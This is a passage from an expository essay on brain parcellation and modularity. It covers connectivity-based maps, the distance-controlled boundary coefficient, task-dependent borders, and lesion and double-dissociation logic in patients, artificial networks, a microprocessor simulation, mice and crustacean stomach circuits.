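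1. Take a point in the auditory region and correlate its signal over time with the signal at each of the 81,923 other points on the cortex. This list of correlations is the point's connectivity profile. Do the same for every point in the region.
2. Average the profiles at each point across all 30 people.
3. Choose a number of parcels, *k*, and start with *k* random profiles as centres. Give each point to the centre that its own profile most resembles, move each centre to the average of its points, and repeat until the groups settle. Hakonen and colleagues did this from 500 random starts and kept the tightest grouping.
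4. Lay the group map over one person's brain and average that person's signal within each parcel. These averages are the reference signals.
5. Give each of the person's points to the parcel whose reference signal it correlates with most. Divide the highest correlation by the second highest to get a confidence value.
6. In each parcel, average the signals of the points with a confidence above 1.3. Average the result with the old reference signal to get a new one.
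7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 ten times. The maps began to settle at about the fifth round.

The "connectivity" here is correlation between signals, not wiring. Two points can have similar profiles without any nerve fibre between them.

The algorithm does not determine *k*, the number of parcels, so Hakonen and colleagues tried every value from 2 to 24 and looked for those at which the maps were more reproducible and better separated than at neighbouring values. These were 4, 6, 11 and 19. They dropped 19 because many of its parcels did not reappear in individual people, and for the same reason they removed one parcel in each hemisphere from the 11-parcel maps. They kept all three remaining maps and suggested that the best number may depend on the function of interest and even on the person. That is reasonable, but it means the method doesn't establish how many modules the auditory cortex has.

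### How to test a border

Step 3 returns *k* parcels whether or not the brain has any borders, so the borders need a separate test. Checking that points in the same parcel respond more alike than points in different parcels isn't enough, because almost any map passes that test. Neighbouring points on the cortex tend to respond alike, and points in the same parcel are, on average, closer together.

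Zhi, King and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating brain parcellations using the distance‐controlled boundary coefficient*, showed how two standard scores for brain maps can mislead. They covered the cortex with 162 randomly placed hexagons. Two points in the same hexagon were 14.5 millimetres apart on average, compared with 25.5 millimetres for two points in adjacent hexagons. These meaningless maps scored high on both measures, and the scores rose as the hexagons got smaller.

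Their solution, the distance-controlled boundary coefficient (DCBC), compares only pairs of points that are equally far apart. It works as follows:

- Give each point a functional profile, such as a list of how strongly it responds to each of many tasks.
- Sort all pairs of points into bins by distance along the cortical surface. Zhi and colleagues used bins one millimetre wide and counted pairs up to 35 millimetres apart.
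- In each bin, find the average correlation between the profiles of pairs within a parcel, and subtract the average correlation of pairs that a border separates.
- Average these differences across the bins, giving more weight to bins with plenty of pairs of both kinds.

In symbols, if bin *i* has *n<sub>w</sub>* pairs within parcels and *n<sub>b</sub>* pairs across borders, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between their average correlations, then

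DCBC = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>*, where *w<sub>i</sub>* is proportional to *n<sub>w</sub>n<sub>b</sub>*/(*n<sub>w</sub>* + *n<sub>b</sub>*)

and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two bins. The 5-millimetre bin has 300 pairs within parcels and 100 across borders, and the difference in correlation is 0.08. The 20-millimetre bin has 100 pairs within and 900 across, and the difference is 0.12. The unscaled weights are 75 and 90, so the DCBC is (75 × 0.08 + 90 × 0.12)/165, or about 0.10. A bin with 5 pairs within and 995 across would have a weight of only about 5, although it contains as many pairs as the 20-millimetre bin.

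A random map should score zero, however finely it divides the brain. In simulations with 1,002 hexagons, the difference between pairs within parcels and pairs across borders was 0.544 without matching for distance. Matching pairs by distance in bins 2.5 millimetres wide reduced the difference to 0.009, and narrower bins reduced the remaining bias further.

Zhi and colleagues then scored 15 published maps. They took the profiles from 24 people who each spent more than five hours in the scanner doing a wide range of motor, cognitive and social tasks. The table shows some of the maps, each labelled with its first author's name or an acronym.

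| Map | What the borders come from | DCBC on task data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desikan | Folds of the cortex | −0.0215 |
| AAL | Folds of the cortex | −0.0066 |
| Destrieux | Folds of the cortex | 0.0112 |
| Fan | Resting signals and anatomy | 0.0275 |
| Glasser | Resting signals and anatomy | 0.0483 |
| Gordon | Resting signals | 0.0876 |
| Yeo, 17 networks | Resting signals | 0.1020 |
| Power | Resting signals | 0.1334 |

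The anatomical maps in this comparison follow the folds of the cortex, not Brodmann's cell layers. They do no better than chance, and the Desikan map does significantly worse. A negative score means that points on opposite sides of a border respond more alike than equally distant points on the same side.

The motor areas show how this can happen. A deep groove called the central sulcus separates the primary motor cortex from the primary area for touch, and the anatomical maps put a border there. But the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand responds much like the part of the touch area that receives signals from the hand. The resting-signal maps tend to put borders between the areas for the foot, hand and mouth, and group movement and touch together. Similarly, in the visual cortex they separate the areas for the centre of the visual field from those for the periphery, instead of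 separating the classical areas V1, V2 and V3.

V1 is still a real region, because its tissue is distinctive. Glasser and colleagues aimed partly to recover areas like it, which is probably why their map scores below most of those based on resting signals alone. Zhi and colleagues say that finding regions with uniform anatomy is unrelated to finding regions with uniform responses, and that the two goals sometimes conflict. A map that scored well on cell types could therefore score badly on the DCBC, and vice versa. The DCBC also measures only whether points respond alike, and a patch of points that respond alike need not have a distinct job.

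The score can detect when a map has too many borders. In one family of nested maps, with 100 to 1,000 parcels, it peaked at around 200 and was not significantly different from chance at 1,000. The two standard scores kept rising up to 1,000 parcels. These are group maps, though, so the extra borders might exist in individual people and score poorly only because their positions vary slightly from person to person.

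### Atlas areas and localized regions

If borders differ between people, an area from a standard atlas may be a poor substitute for a region found with a localizer. *Large-scale intrinsic connectivity is consistent across varying task demands* reports this problem in an experiment on simple visual and motor tasks. The researchers wanted to classify the Glasser areas as active or inactive during a task. But in individual people, the clusters of active tissue were often smaller than the areas or did not line up with them, so the researchers had to divide the areas to fit each person's activity.

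Averaging over an atlas area that fits a specialised region badly hides the specialisation. Suppose a face region fills a quarter of an atlas area and responds four times as strongly to faces as to objects, say 2.0 against 0.5. If the rest of the area responds to both at 1.0, the averages for the whole area are 1.25 for faces and 0.875 for objects, so a preference of four to one shrinks to about 1.4 to one. A researcher who used only the atlas could conclude that the brain has no strongly specialised region there.

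Hakonen and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch within the auditory cortex. Averaged over five comparisons, such as speech against noise, task responses varied less within a person's own parcels than within the group's parcels or other people's. But in the left hemisphere, the group map fitted best for the effect of seeing a speaker's lips on the processing of noisy speech. On the whole, a standard atlas area still did not reproduce the selectivity of regions that researchers located in the individual.

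### Do the borders move with the task?

Making one map for each person would not solve that problem if each person has more than one, as Salehi, Greene and colleagues (2020) argue in *There is no single functional atlas even for a single individual*. They used many scanning sessions from one person, recorded under different task conditions, so the anatomy was the same in every scan. They also started the parcellation algorithm from the same atlas each time, so any differences had to come from the signals.

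Salehi and colleagues found that maps from different sessions of the same task were significantly more alike than maps from different tasks (*p* < 0.001), even when they reduced each map to a list of parcel sizes and ignored where the parcels were. A model they trained on the maps could identify the task from the map alone in data it had not seen. The results held in two other datasets and with different numbers of parcels. Constable, a co-author, reports that the task remains identifiable even from maps with 5,000 parcels.

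These results rule out random error as the whole explanation, because random error would not take the same form every time a person did the same task. They are less informative about how far the borders moved, because a model can distinguish two tasks by a tiny but consistent difference. Other researchers have pointed out that Salehi and colleagues' maps for different tasks still corresponded closely.

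A more technical criticism is that parcellation algorithms may exaggerate small changes. If the signal changes slightly in one place, a few points switch parcels, the parcel averages shift, and more points then switch. Constable replies that the connections between points also change with the task inside the parcels of a fixed atlas, where no border can move, and that these changes are consistent enough to identify the task too. This is good evidence that the signals really change. The borders could still be fixed, though, because the same changes could occur if each parcel contained smaller fixed parts that work together only in some tasks.

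The three-unit system shows how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart. Suppose the units lie in a row, and we record them only during sub-task P or while the system is idle. Units 1 and 2 behave identically, unit 3 is silent, and an algorithm asked for two parcels puts the border between 2 and 3. If we record during Q instead of P, units 2 and 3 behave identically and the border goes between 1 and 2. The border will move the same way every time, so anyone could identify the sub-task from the map.

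If we use all eight moments, no two units behave alike, so there are three parcels and two borders. Recordings P and Q each revealed a different one of these borders, so on this description neither border moved. The parcels are also still there at moment 7, because a parcel doesn't have to be active to exist.

Zhi and colleagues offer what is essentially a reply to Salehi and colleagues. They accept that correlations across the cortex change with the task, but argue that a "basic scaffold" underlies them, because maps made from people at rest predict where responses change across dozens of tasks. Some borders do appear only in some recordings, such as the one between the left-hand and right-hand regions. At rest, the two regions' signals are usually so highly correlated that they end up in one parcel, but they separate once the recordings include tasks in which people move one hand at a time.

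In *A hierarchical Bayesian brain parcellation framework for fusion of functional imaging datasets*, Zhi, Shahshahani and colleagues (2025) tested the reply on the cerebellum, a densely folded structure at the back of the brain. They made a map from each of six sets of task data, which had different people and different selections of tasks, and scored the maps on a seventh set. Every map scored above zero, even those from sets with only movements or only memory and attention tasks. A combined map built from all six sets outscored the best single-set map. Only two sets revealed a border around the foot region, and one of them gave a poor map of another part of the cerebellum, which other sets mapped better. The combined map kept the foot region and drew on those other sets for the rest.

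A map's positive score on unfamiliar tasks is hard to explain if every task has its own layout. However, the score shows only that the layouts overlap more than they would by chance, and the borders could still shift by a few millimetres. The experiment also used the cerebellum, whereas Salehi and colleagues divided the whole brain. In the 2025 paper, Zhi and colleagues leave open whether separate maps for different states are better, and they report systematic differences between maps from rest and maps from tasks.

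The auditory-cortex data show roughly how large the effect is. Hakonen and colleagues compared pairs of maps using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of points two parcels share, divided by the number of points in the first parcel plus the number in the second. It is 100 percent if the parcels are identical. They averaged the coefficient over all parcels in a map.

| Maps compared | Average overlap |
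| --- | --- |
| Same person, two resting sessions | 69–78% |
| Same person, rest and task | 62–73% |
| Different people, both at rest | 57–68% |

Switching from rest to a task reduced the overlap between maps of the same person, significantly in five of the six cases (three numbers of parcels in each of two hemispheres). But across these cases, two resting maps of the same person already failed to match by 22 to 31 percentage points, and the switch added only about 5 to 7, so most of the apparent movement would have occurred without it. A person's task maps were also more like their own resting map than like other people's task maps, so the maps differed more between people than between rest and task. The tasks only involved listening, and a larger change of activity might have had a larger effect.

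*Functional System and Areal Organization of a Highly Sampled Individual Human Brain* (Laumann, Gordon and colleagues, 2015) also supports a stable layout. Its map of one person's brain, based on a very large amount of data, was reproducible and agreed with that person's responses to tasks.

Part of the disagreement is about what a region is. Constable defines function as different subsets of neurons acting together under different conditions. If a region is the set of neurons acting together at a given moment, its borders move whenever that set changes. Zhi and colleagues define a region as a set of points with similar responses across many tasks. A border between such regions cannot depend on the current task, because it is based on responses across all the tasks.

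Whether borders move is still a factual question. If a common layout exists, each task's map should be a merger of smaller fixed parcels, as in the three-unit system. If borders move, some should cut through the parcels of even a very fine map. Constable expects such cuts at ever finer scales, down to the single neuron, and notes that one voxel can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, which need not all respond alike. The finding with 5,000 parcels fits his view, but being able to identify a task doesn't show whether parcels have been cut or only regrouped.

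### Borders that change within minutes

If borders move between tasks, they might also move within one. In *Unraveling reproducible dynamic states of individual brain functional parcellation*, Boukhdhir, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for such changes in ten people who were each scanned at rest for five hours. They cut the recordings into windows of between three and four minutes and parcellated each one separately. Then they chose one voxel as a seed and noted which parcel contained it in each window.

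An algorithm grouped the windows in which the seed's parcel had a similar shape, with a minimum Dice overlap of 0.3. Boukhdhir and colleagues kept the groups that contained more than a tenth of the parcellations and called them states. For each state, they mapped how often each voxel belonged to the seed's parcel.

They did this separately for two halves of each person's data. In many cases, a state's maps from the two halves had a correlation of over 0.9. On average, more than 70 percent of the maps were most similar to another map from the same person, compared with roughly 10 percent expected by chance. Seeds in the cingulate cortex, which takes part in many kinds of task, had more states than a seed in the visual cortex. Boukhdhir and colleagues conclude that an ordinary parcellation mistakenly averages several distinct states into one.

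The evidence that something recurs is strong, but the evidence for distinct states is weaker. A clustering algorithm will divide even a continuous range of shapes into groups, and if the range is similar in both halves of the data, the groups can be too. The parcellation algorithm can also settle on different solutions for the same window. Boukhdhir and colleagues ran it five times per window and pooled the results, so two solutions that it tends to alternate between could look like two brain states. Because everyone was at rest, the study also had no task that could be used to test whether a change of state went with a change in what the person was doing.

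### Four sources of fuzziness

In all of these studies, some points near a border are hard to assign to a region. Researchers call these borders fuzzy, but the word covers four different problems, and more scanning solves only one of them.

**Measurement blur.** The brain may have a sharp border that the data are too noisy to show. In the cerebellum study, Zhi and colleagues made individual maps from increasing amounts of data and scored them on new tasks. With 10 minutes of data, the individual maps' average DCBC was 0.088, worse than the group map's. They matched the group map with about 60 minutes of data and were significantly better with 110. With 160 minutes, their average reached 0.175. Another remedy is to combine the two sources, relying on the group map wherever the individual data are uncertain. With 10 minutes of scanning, this worked about as well as 100 minutes of individual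 data alone.

**Differences between people.** A group map can be fuzzy even if everyone in the group has sharp borders. If a point belongs to parcel A in 60 percent of people and to parcel B in the rest, its probability of being in A on the group map will be 60 percent. Scanning more people makes that figure more exact but does not move it towards 0 or 100. To find out which parcel the point belongs to in one person, researchers have to map that person's brain. Some of the difference between people may come from the way researchers line up brains before comparing them. They usually match the folds, which is less accurate where the folds vary, as in the auditory cortex. Hakonen and colleagues checked whether people with similar folds or similar cortical thickness had similar maps, and found no such relationship.

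Function may vary along a gradient, changing steadily across the cortex with no border to find. Margulies and colleagues (2016) arranged points of the cortex by how similar their connectivity was. The main axis ran from the sensory and motor areas to the default-mode network, a set of regions that is especially active when people are not attending to the outside world. A point's position on such an axis is a number, and dividing the axis into regions means choosing where to cut.

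Zhi and colleagues argue that the DCBC provides evidence on whether function varies only in smooth gradients. If it did, two points a given distance apart would be equally similar whether or not a border ran between them, and maps should not consistently score above zero on new tasks. Many do score above zero. But this argument excludes only gradients that are equally steep everywhere. For example, six evenly spaced points might have responses of 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. A border in the middle would pass the test, because neighbours on the same side differ by 1 and neighbours across it differ by 3, but the response could still rise smoothly from 2 to 5. A positive score therefore shows that function changes faster at the border than elsewhere, but not whether the change is abrupt enough to count as an edge. Zhi and colleagues also consider it an open question whether hard borders are a useful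 description of the brain.

*The Fuzzy Brain*, a 2012 paper by the philosopher Philipp Haueis, applies theories of vagueness to brain maps and distinguishes vagueness from imprecise measurement. The word "region" may be vague in the way "heap" is, with clear cases and borderline cases but no exact point where one ends and the other begins. Researchers can get a definite answer by setting a threshold, such as a minimum correlation, but a different threshold would fit the meaning of "region" equally well.

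Unit 2 is a borderline case of this sort. Over the eight moments, its activity has a correlation of 0.45 with both unit 1 and unit 3, while units 1 and 3 have a correlation of −0.6 with each other. If we insist on two parcels, unit 2 fits equally well in either. The table has no noise, covers only one system, and shows no smooth slope between the units. We already know everything unit 2 did, so recording the same eight moments again would not tell us which side of the border it is on.

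## Damage and silencing as tests

Connections and correlations can show which units form a group, but a unit can be active during a sub-task that doesn't need it. To find out what a sub-task needs, researchers remove or silence part of the system and see what fails. This is called ablation. In people, they study damage from strokes, head injuries and surgery. In an artificial network, they can set the activity of chosen units to zero, delete one direction in the activity of many units, or keep only selected weights.

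### From a deficit to a module

In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Martin Davies lists three assumptions needed to infer a module from a patient's deficit. The first is that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. The second is that damage can weaken or delete components but can't add new ones. The third is that all healthy people have the same components, since otherwise one patient's deficits would be no guide to anyone else's mind.

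The simplest evidence is a single dissociation, in which a patient fails at one task and succeeds at another. After surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain, the patient HM could not form lasting memories of new events, but he could still repeat six digits in order and five in reverse. This does not show that long-term and short-term memory are separate, because it also fits the leading model of the 1960s, in which every new memory had to pass through short-term memory first. On that model, long-term memory depends on everything short-term memory does plus some additional processes, and HM had lost only those additional processes.

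A single dissociation can also arise because one task is harder than the other. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk normally but can't run. Walking also depends on the knee, but puts less strain on it.

The patient KF had the opposite problem to HM. After a head injury, he could recall only the first of two digits, but he formed new long-term memories normally. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he replied that such a patient was theoretically impossible. HM and KF form a double dissociation, which led researchers to favour models in which information can reach long-term memory without going through the short-term store for spoken material.

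The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, required the two patients to have damage in different parts of the brain. Later researchers mostly dropped this condition because they wanted to divide the mind into components, regardless of how the brain is laid out.

Damage to a single part can produce two opposite deficits. Suppose two tasks depend on the same part, and as damage increases, performance on task I holds steady at first and then collapses, while performance on task II declines steadily. Mild damage can then impair task II more than task I, while severe damage can do the reverse.

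| | Task I, % correct | Task II, % correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient A, mild damage | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B, severe damage | 20 | 40 |

If patient A does better on task I than on task II, and patient B does the reverse, the result looks like a double dissociation even when A outperforms B on both tasks. Shallice instead required A to do better than B on task I and B to do better than A on task II. Different amounts of damage to a single part can't produce that pattern if more damage never helps, because the patient with less damage would do at least as well on both tasks.

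Sternberg's test of separate modifiability has the same crossed form, but the experimenter changes a healthy person's task instead of studying damage. His modules are processes, so two of them could pass the test even if the same neurons carried out both.

### A double dissociation with a shared unit

In the three-unit system, we can silence each unit in turn.

| Unit silenced | Sub-task P | Sub-task Q |
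| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | fails | works |
| 2 | fails | fails |
| 3 | works | fails |

P needs units 1 and 2, and Q needs units 2 and 3, so each mechanism shares half of its units with the other. Units 1 and 3 still give a perfect double dissociation, which also meets Shallice's stricter condition. The double dissociation shows that each sub-task needs something the other does not, but the two can still have parts in common. Davies makes the same point about overlapping systems.

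The row for unit 2 would show the overlap, but researchers who study patients tend to discount this kind of result, because an injury that impairs two tasks may have hit two separate but neighbouring parts. So a researcher with one patient for each row might put most weight on the first and third rows, and draw P and Q as separate boxes.

Davies also describes double dissociations in systems that have no part belonging to only one of the tasks. Two components might both serve both tasks, with task I relying more on the first and task II more on the second. Partial damage to the first would then impair task I more, and partial damage to the second would impair task II more. In an example from Shallice, which has no relevant components at all, one patient can see at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15, and another can see at 15 but not at 9. It makes little sense to call the two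 positions separate modules, since both are places on one continuous map.

### Plaut's network

These possibilities were theoretical until researchers began to damage artificial networks. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) used a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings to study the double dissociation between concrete and abstract words. The patient PW could read 67 percent of concrete words but 13 percent of abstract words, while the patient CAV could read 36 percent of concrete words and 55 percent of abstract ones.

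The network had 32 units for letters and 98 for features of meaning, and it learned 40 words. Forward connections from the letter units, through 10 hidden units, produced a rough version of a word's meaning. Connections between the meaning units and 10 "clean-up" units then refined it over several steps. Concrete words had more features than abstract ones, so they gained more from the clean-up.

Removing 20 percent of the connections from the letters to the hidden units severely impaired the network's performance on abstract words and largely spared its performance on concrete ones. Removing 70 percent of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired performance on concrete words more than on abstract ones. Every connection was involved in processing both kinds of word, so the network had no separate module for either, although researchers would usually infer one for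 each from these results.

Plaut also warned about relying on single patients, because lesions of the same size did not all have the same effect. Malharin and colleagues studied this variation in a simpler network, which had 51 letter units, 113 meaning units and no hidden layer. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 percent of the connections at random.

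Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 simulated patients did worse on concrete words. A double dissociation could therefore come from damage to a single set of connections. But Malharin and colleagues counted a network as impaired on whichever kind of word produced output further from the correct meaning, however small the difference, so some of the concrete-word deficits may have been slight. And when they damaged the connections among the meaning units, nearly all the networks did worse on concrete words, so even this network had some division of labour.

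Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), uses that division to reply to Plaut. Plaut's two sets of connections differ in how much they contribute to each kind of word, so one would expect opposite deficits, and the only disagreement is about whether to call the two sets "modules". This seems right, but a researcher who had only the patients' scores would still have been wrong about what the two parts did.

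Bullinaria is also concerned that in a small network, one connection can supply most of a unit's input, so random damage may produce deficits in either direction. He found that these effects disappeared in larger networks, but this could take tens or even hundreds of times more hidden units than the task required. Plaut's layers of 10 units are small by this standard, although Bullinaria doesn't attribute Plaut's result to their size. He accepts that a large network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation in at least one case, between common irregular items and rare regular ones.

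Davies replies more generally that a double dissociation was meant as evidence, not proof, so we have to ask how probable it would be under each explanation. Plunkett and Bandelow ran one of the few studies that allow such a calculation. They trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1 percent of the connections. By their strictest criterion, 126 copies lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, and one copy did the reverse.

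If we pick two of these copies at random, the chance of getting one of each kind is 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million. To know how much evidence a double dissociation gives for separate routes, we would need the same figure for a network with separate routes for regular and irregular verbs. If that figure is higher, a double dissociation favours separate routes. Davies suggests this experiment but has no result for it.

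The figure of 1.3 in a million also holds only if the two patients are a random pair. Neurologists don't publish pairs at random, and the patients who become famous are those with unusually clear deficits. Someone who searched all 13,720 copies would be certain to find the double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that opposite deficits in a single network are just the two tails of a bell curve. A series of unselected patients is therefore much better evidence than two patients chosen for their clear deficits.

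### Three games on a microprocessor

Nobody knows for certain what the modules of a brain are, so it is hard to check whether lesion experiments identify them correctly. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by using a system that engineers already understand. They took a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles, accurate down to each of its 3,510 transistors. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

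Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a naive researcher could conclude that one of them was a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Finding one transistor necessary only for *Donkey Kong* and another necessary only for *Space Invaders* would be a double dissociation.

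Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors form parts such as adders and registers, which do simple operations for any program that needs them. The processor has real modules with names and known positions, but none is for a particular game. An earlier paper, *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, reached a similar conclusion by systematically damaging a simple electrical system.

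I don't think the lesions themselves were at fault here.

The results correctly show which transistors each game needs. It is a mistake to conclude that a transistor is for one game because that game is the only one of the three that needs it. Testing a fourth game could show that a supposed *Donkey Kong* transistor has wider uses, but no additional game could make the transistor more specific.

Jonas and Kording partly blame the choice of behaviour. Starting a game uses many operations, and they suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They add that neuroscientists also struggle to find a behaviour that requires only one thing from the brain. Removing larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might also have separated functions more clearly, though they would not count that as understanding the system.

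Lesions are harder to interpret in a brain than in a processor, because brains have more redundancy and can reorganise after damage. The objection that a brain is not a processor therefore doesn't justify the lesion method.

### Parts that cover for each other

The 1,565 removals without effect are also ambiguous. The removed part may do nothing during the task, or another part may be able to do its job. Suppose sub-task P can use either unit 1 or unit 2. Silencing just one of them would change nothing, so if we tested units one at a time, we would conclude that P needs neither, even though it fails when both are silenced.

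The remedy is to silence combinations. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, summarises the results as one number per unit. Let *v*(*S*) be how well the system performs when only the units in the set *S* are working. Switch the units on one at a time in some order, and record how much performance changes when unit *i* comes on. The Shapley value of unit *i* is the average of this change over all possible orders:

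φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out unit *i*, where |*S*| is the number of units in *S* and *n* is the number of units in the system. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the units in *S* come before *i*.

Three units can be switched on in six orders. In the original system, P starts to work when the second of units 1 and 2 comes on. That is unit 1 in three orders and unit 2 in the other three, so each has a value of one half for P, and unit 3 has a value of zero. For Q, units 2 and 3 have one half each. If we score the system by how many sub-tasks it can perform, unit 2 has a value of 1, and units 1 and 3 have one half each. The values add up to the intact system's score, 2, as Shapley values always do when the system scores zero with every unit off.

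But if P could use either unit, units 1 and 2 would still have a value of one half each, because whichever came on first would get all the credit. The values show that both units matter, which single lesions miss, but they don't show whether the units are partners or substitutes. To find out, we can take the value of the pair as a single unit and subtract the value each member has when the other is off. The result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for partners and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for substitutes.

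Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single lesions with Shapley values in a network of 19 neurons that played *Space Invaders*. The network's average score was 337, while random moves averaged 148 and a person averaged 1,652.

One of its output neurons stood for doing nothing. Removing this neuron and all 11 of its connections made little difference to the score. Yet removing only the neuron's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. This is strange, because the larger lesion includes the smaller one.

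The self-connection was inhibitory and kept the do-nothing neuron quiet. Without it, an input from another neuron drove the do-nothing neuron so strongly that the player froze. Removing that input as well restored the score. Neurologists have also seen a second lesion partly reverse the effect of the first in cats and people.

In the Shapley analysis, the do-nothing neuron ranked highest among the neurons, and the input that drove it had a negative value. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give a biased picture, but that depends on the question. Removing the do-nothing neuron from the intact network did very little, so its high value must come mostly from combinations in which other parts were already missing. A single lesion is therefore better for predicting the effect of one small injury.

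Testing every combination also takes a lot of computation. Nineteen neurons have 524,288 combinations, and each additional neuron doubles the number. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, but only 100 for pairs of connections, which was all they could feasibly compute. They stress that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes.

A later paper, *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), explains the method with an orchestra. Each violinist has a small value because the others can cover for them, but losing the whole string section would badly hurt the performance. A player who makes mistakes can have a negative value. The paper also notes a serious limitation of the method, that it gives each player one number for the entire performance, however much or little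 they play in each passage.

### Silencing for part of a task

In the three-unit system, the effect of silencing unit 2 also depends on timing. If we silence it only at moments 1, 2 and 5, P fails and Q works. If we silence it only at moments 3, 4 and 6, Q fails and P works. Silencing it at moments 7 and 8 has no effect. A double dissociation can therefore come from silencing one unit at different times, rather than silencing different units.

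Unlike a permanent lesion, this shows that P doesn't need unit 2 while Q is running. It doesn't settle whether modules are places or patterns, since unit 2 could be one shared part or belong to a different module in each sub-task.

In mice, researchers can silence a patch of cortex with light. They breed mice whose inhibitory neurons carry a light-sensitive protein. Blue light on the patch activates these neurons, which then suppress the excitatory neurons around them. The silencing starts and stops within a fraction of a second, which leaves the brain little time to reorganise.

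Guo and colleagues (2014), in *Flow of cortical activity underlying a tactile decision in mice*, applied this method across the cortex. Mice felt the position of an object with their whiskers, waited, and then licked left or right to report it. The cortical area for the whiskers was critical while the mice were feeling the object. During the wait, silencing a motor area at the front of one hemisphere biased the mice towards licking on that side. This suggests that different cortical areas do successive parts of the task, although silencing one area can also disturb distant areas that depend on its signals.

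*Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making* used a similar design to study a decision that depends on context. A tone signalled whether the mouse should lick in response to a later movement of its whisker. In a third of the trials, the researchers silenced one of six areas, either around the tone, during the delay, or from 50 milliseconds before the whisker movement to 200 milliseconds after it. The effect on licking depended on both the area and the period.

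How long a brain area is needed can depend on the rest of the task. In *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex*, mice had to detect a change in an image. The researchers silenced the primary visual cortex either from the moment of the change or from 200 milliseconds later. The later silencing left the cortex's first response to the image intact and impaired mice only when their reactions were slow. The visual cortex was needed for longer in mice that also had to listen for changes in a sound, even though the images were the same.

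The number of necessary areas can change with the task. Pinto and colleagues (2019), in *Task-dependent changes in the large-scale dynamics and necessity of cortical regions*, trained mice to run through a virtual maze and turn left or right at the end. When a visible cue guided the turn, there were only a few areas where silencing impaired the mice. When the mice had to add up evidence along the way or remember it, silencing areas across much of the upper surface of the cortex impaired them. Harder tasks may recruit more modules, or they may expose small contributions that easier tasks can do without.

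Arlt and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation*, tested mice with different training histories on the same simple navigation task. Two areas towards the back of the cortex were mostly dispensable for the task, but they were essential in mice that had previously trained on more complex ones. Difficulty alone can't explain this difference, since the task was the same. The result also conflicts with the assumption that all healthy individuals use the same components to do a task, which researchers need to combine evidence from different patients.

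## Regions that serve several sub-tasks

If training can change which parts of the brain an animal needs for a task, the parts it needs might also change from one minute to the next. The clearest evidence that they do comes from the neurons that move the stomachs of crabs and lobsters.

### Neurons that change circuits

These neurons are in a cluster called the stomatogastric ganglion. According to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*, it has 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species, and produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm filters food and repeats about once a second. The gastric mill rhythm chews food and takes 5 to 15 seconds per cycle.

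Each neuron sends its fibre down a particular nerve to a particular stomach muscle, so researchers can recognise the same neuron in every animal. They put electrodes on the nerves to record which neurons fire in bursts and when. Matching parts between individuals is harder in most other nervous systems.

Many of the neurons that produce the pyloric and gastric rhythms can switch between them, though researchers used to think that each rhythm had its own group of neurons. In the crab *Cancer borealis*, the ventricular dilator (VD) neuron is classed as pyloric but can fire in time with the gastric rhythm, and the lateral gastric (LG) neuron, classed as gastric, can fire in time with the pyloric rhythm. Switching is not enough to make either neuron a member of both circuits, because it could be passively following whichever rhythm the other neurons produce.

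To test whether the neurons VD and LG help generate a rhythm or only follow it, experimenters disturbed each one while a rhythm was running. Disturbing a neuron that only follows should change just its own bursts, while disturbing one that helps generate the rhythm should shift the later cycles. Without a gastric rhythm, disturbing either neuron could reset the pyloric rhythm. During a strong gastric rhythm, disturbing either neuron could reset the gastric rhythm instead. So both neurons can help generate whichever rhythm they are firing with.

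A neuron can also take part in the fast and slow rhythms at the same time. In the recordings in *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*, VD alternates with LG over the slow cycle and also fires in time with the fast one. VD is much like unit 2 in the three-unit system, except that unit 2 never has to do both jobs at once.

In lobsters, neurons from separate circuits can join to form a new circuit that operates differently from any of the originals. Meyrand, Simmers and Moulins found in *Construction of a pattern-generating circuit with neurons of different networks* (1991) that the circuit for a swallowing-like movement forms this way, and only under a particular modulatory input. In *Dynamic construction of a neural-network from multiple pattern generators* (1994), that input is the rhythmic firing of a single pair of neurons, the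 PS cells.

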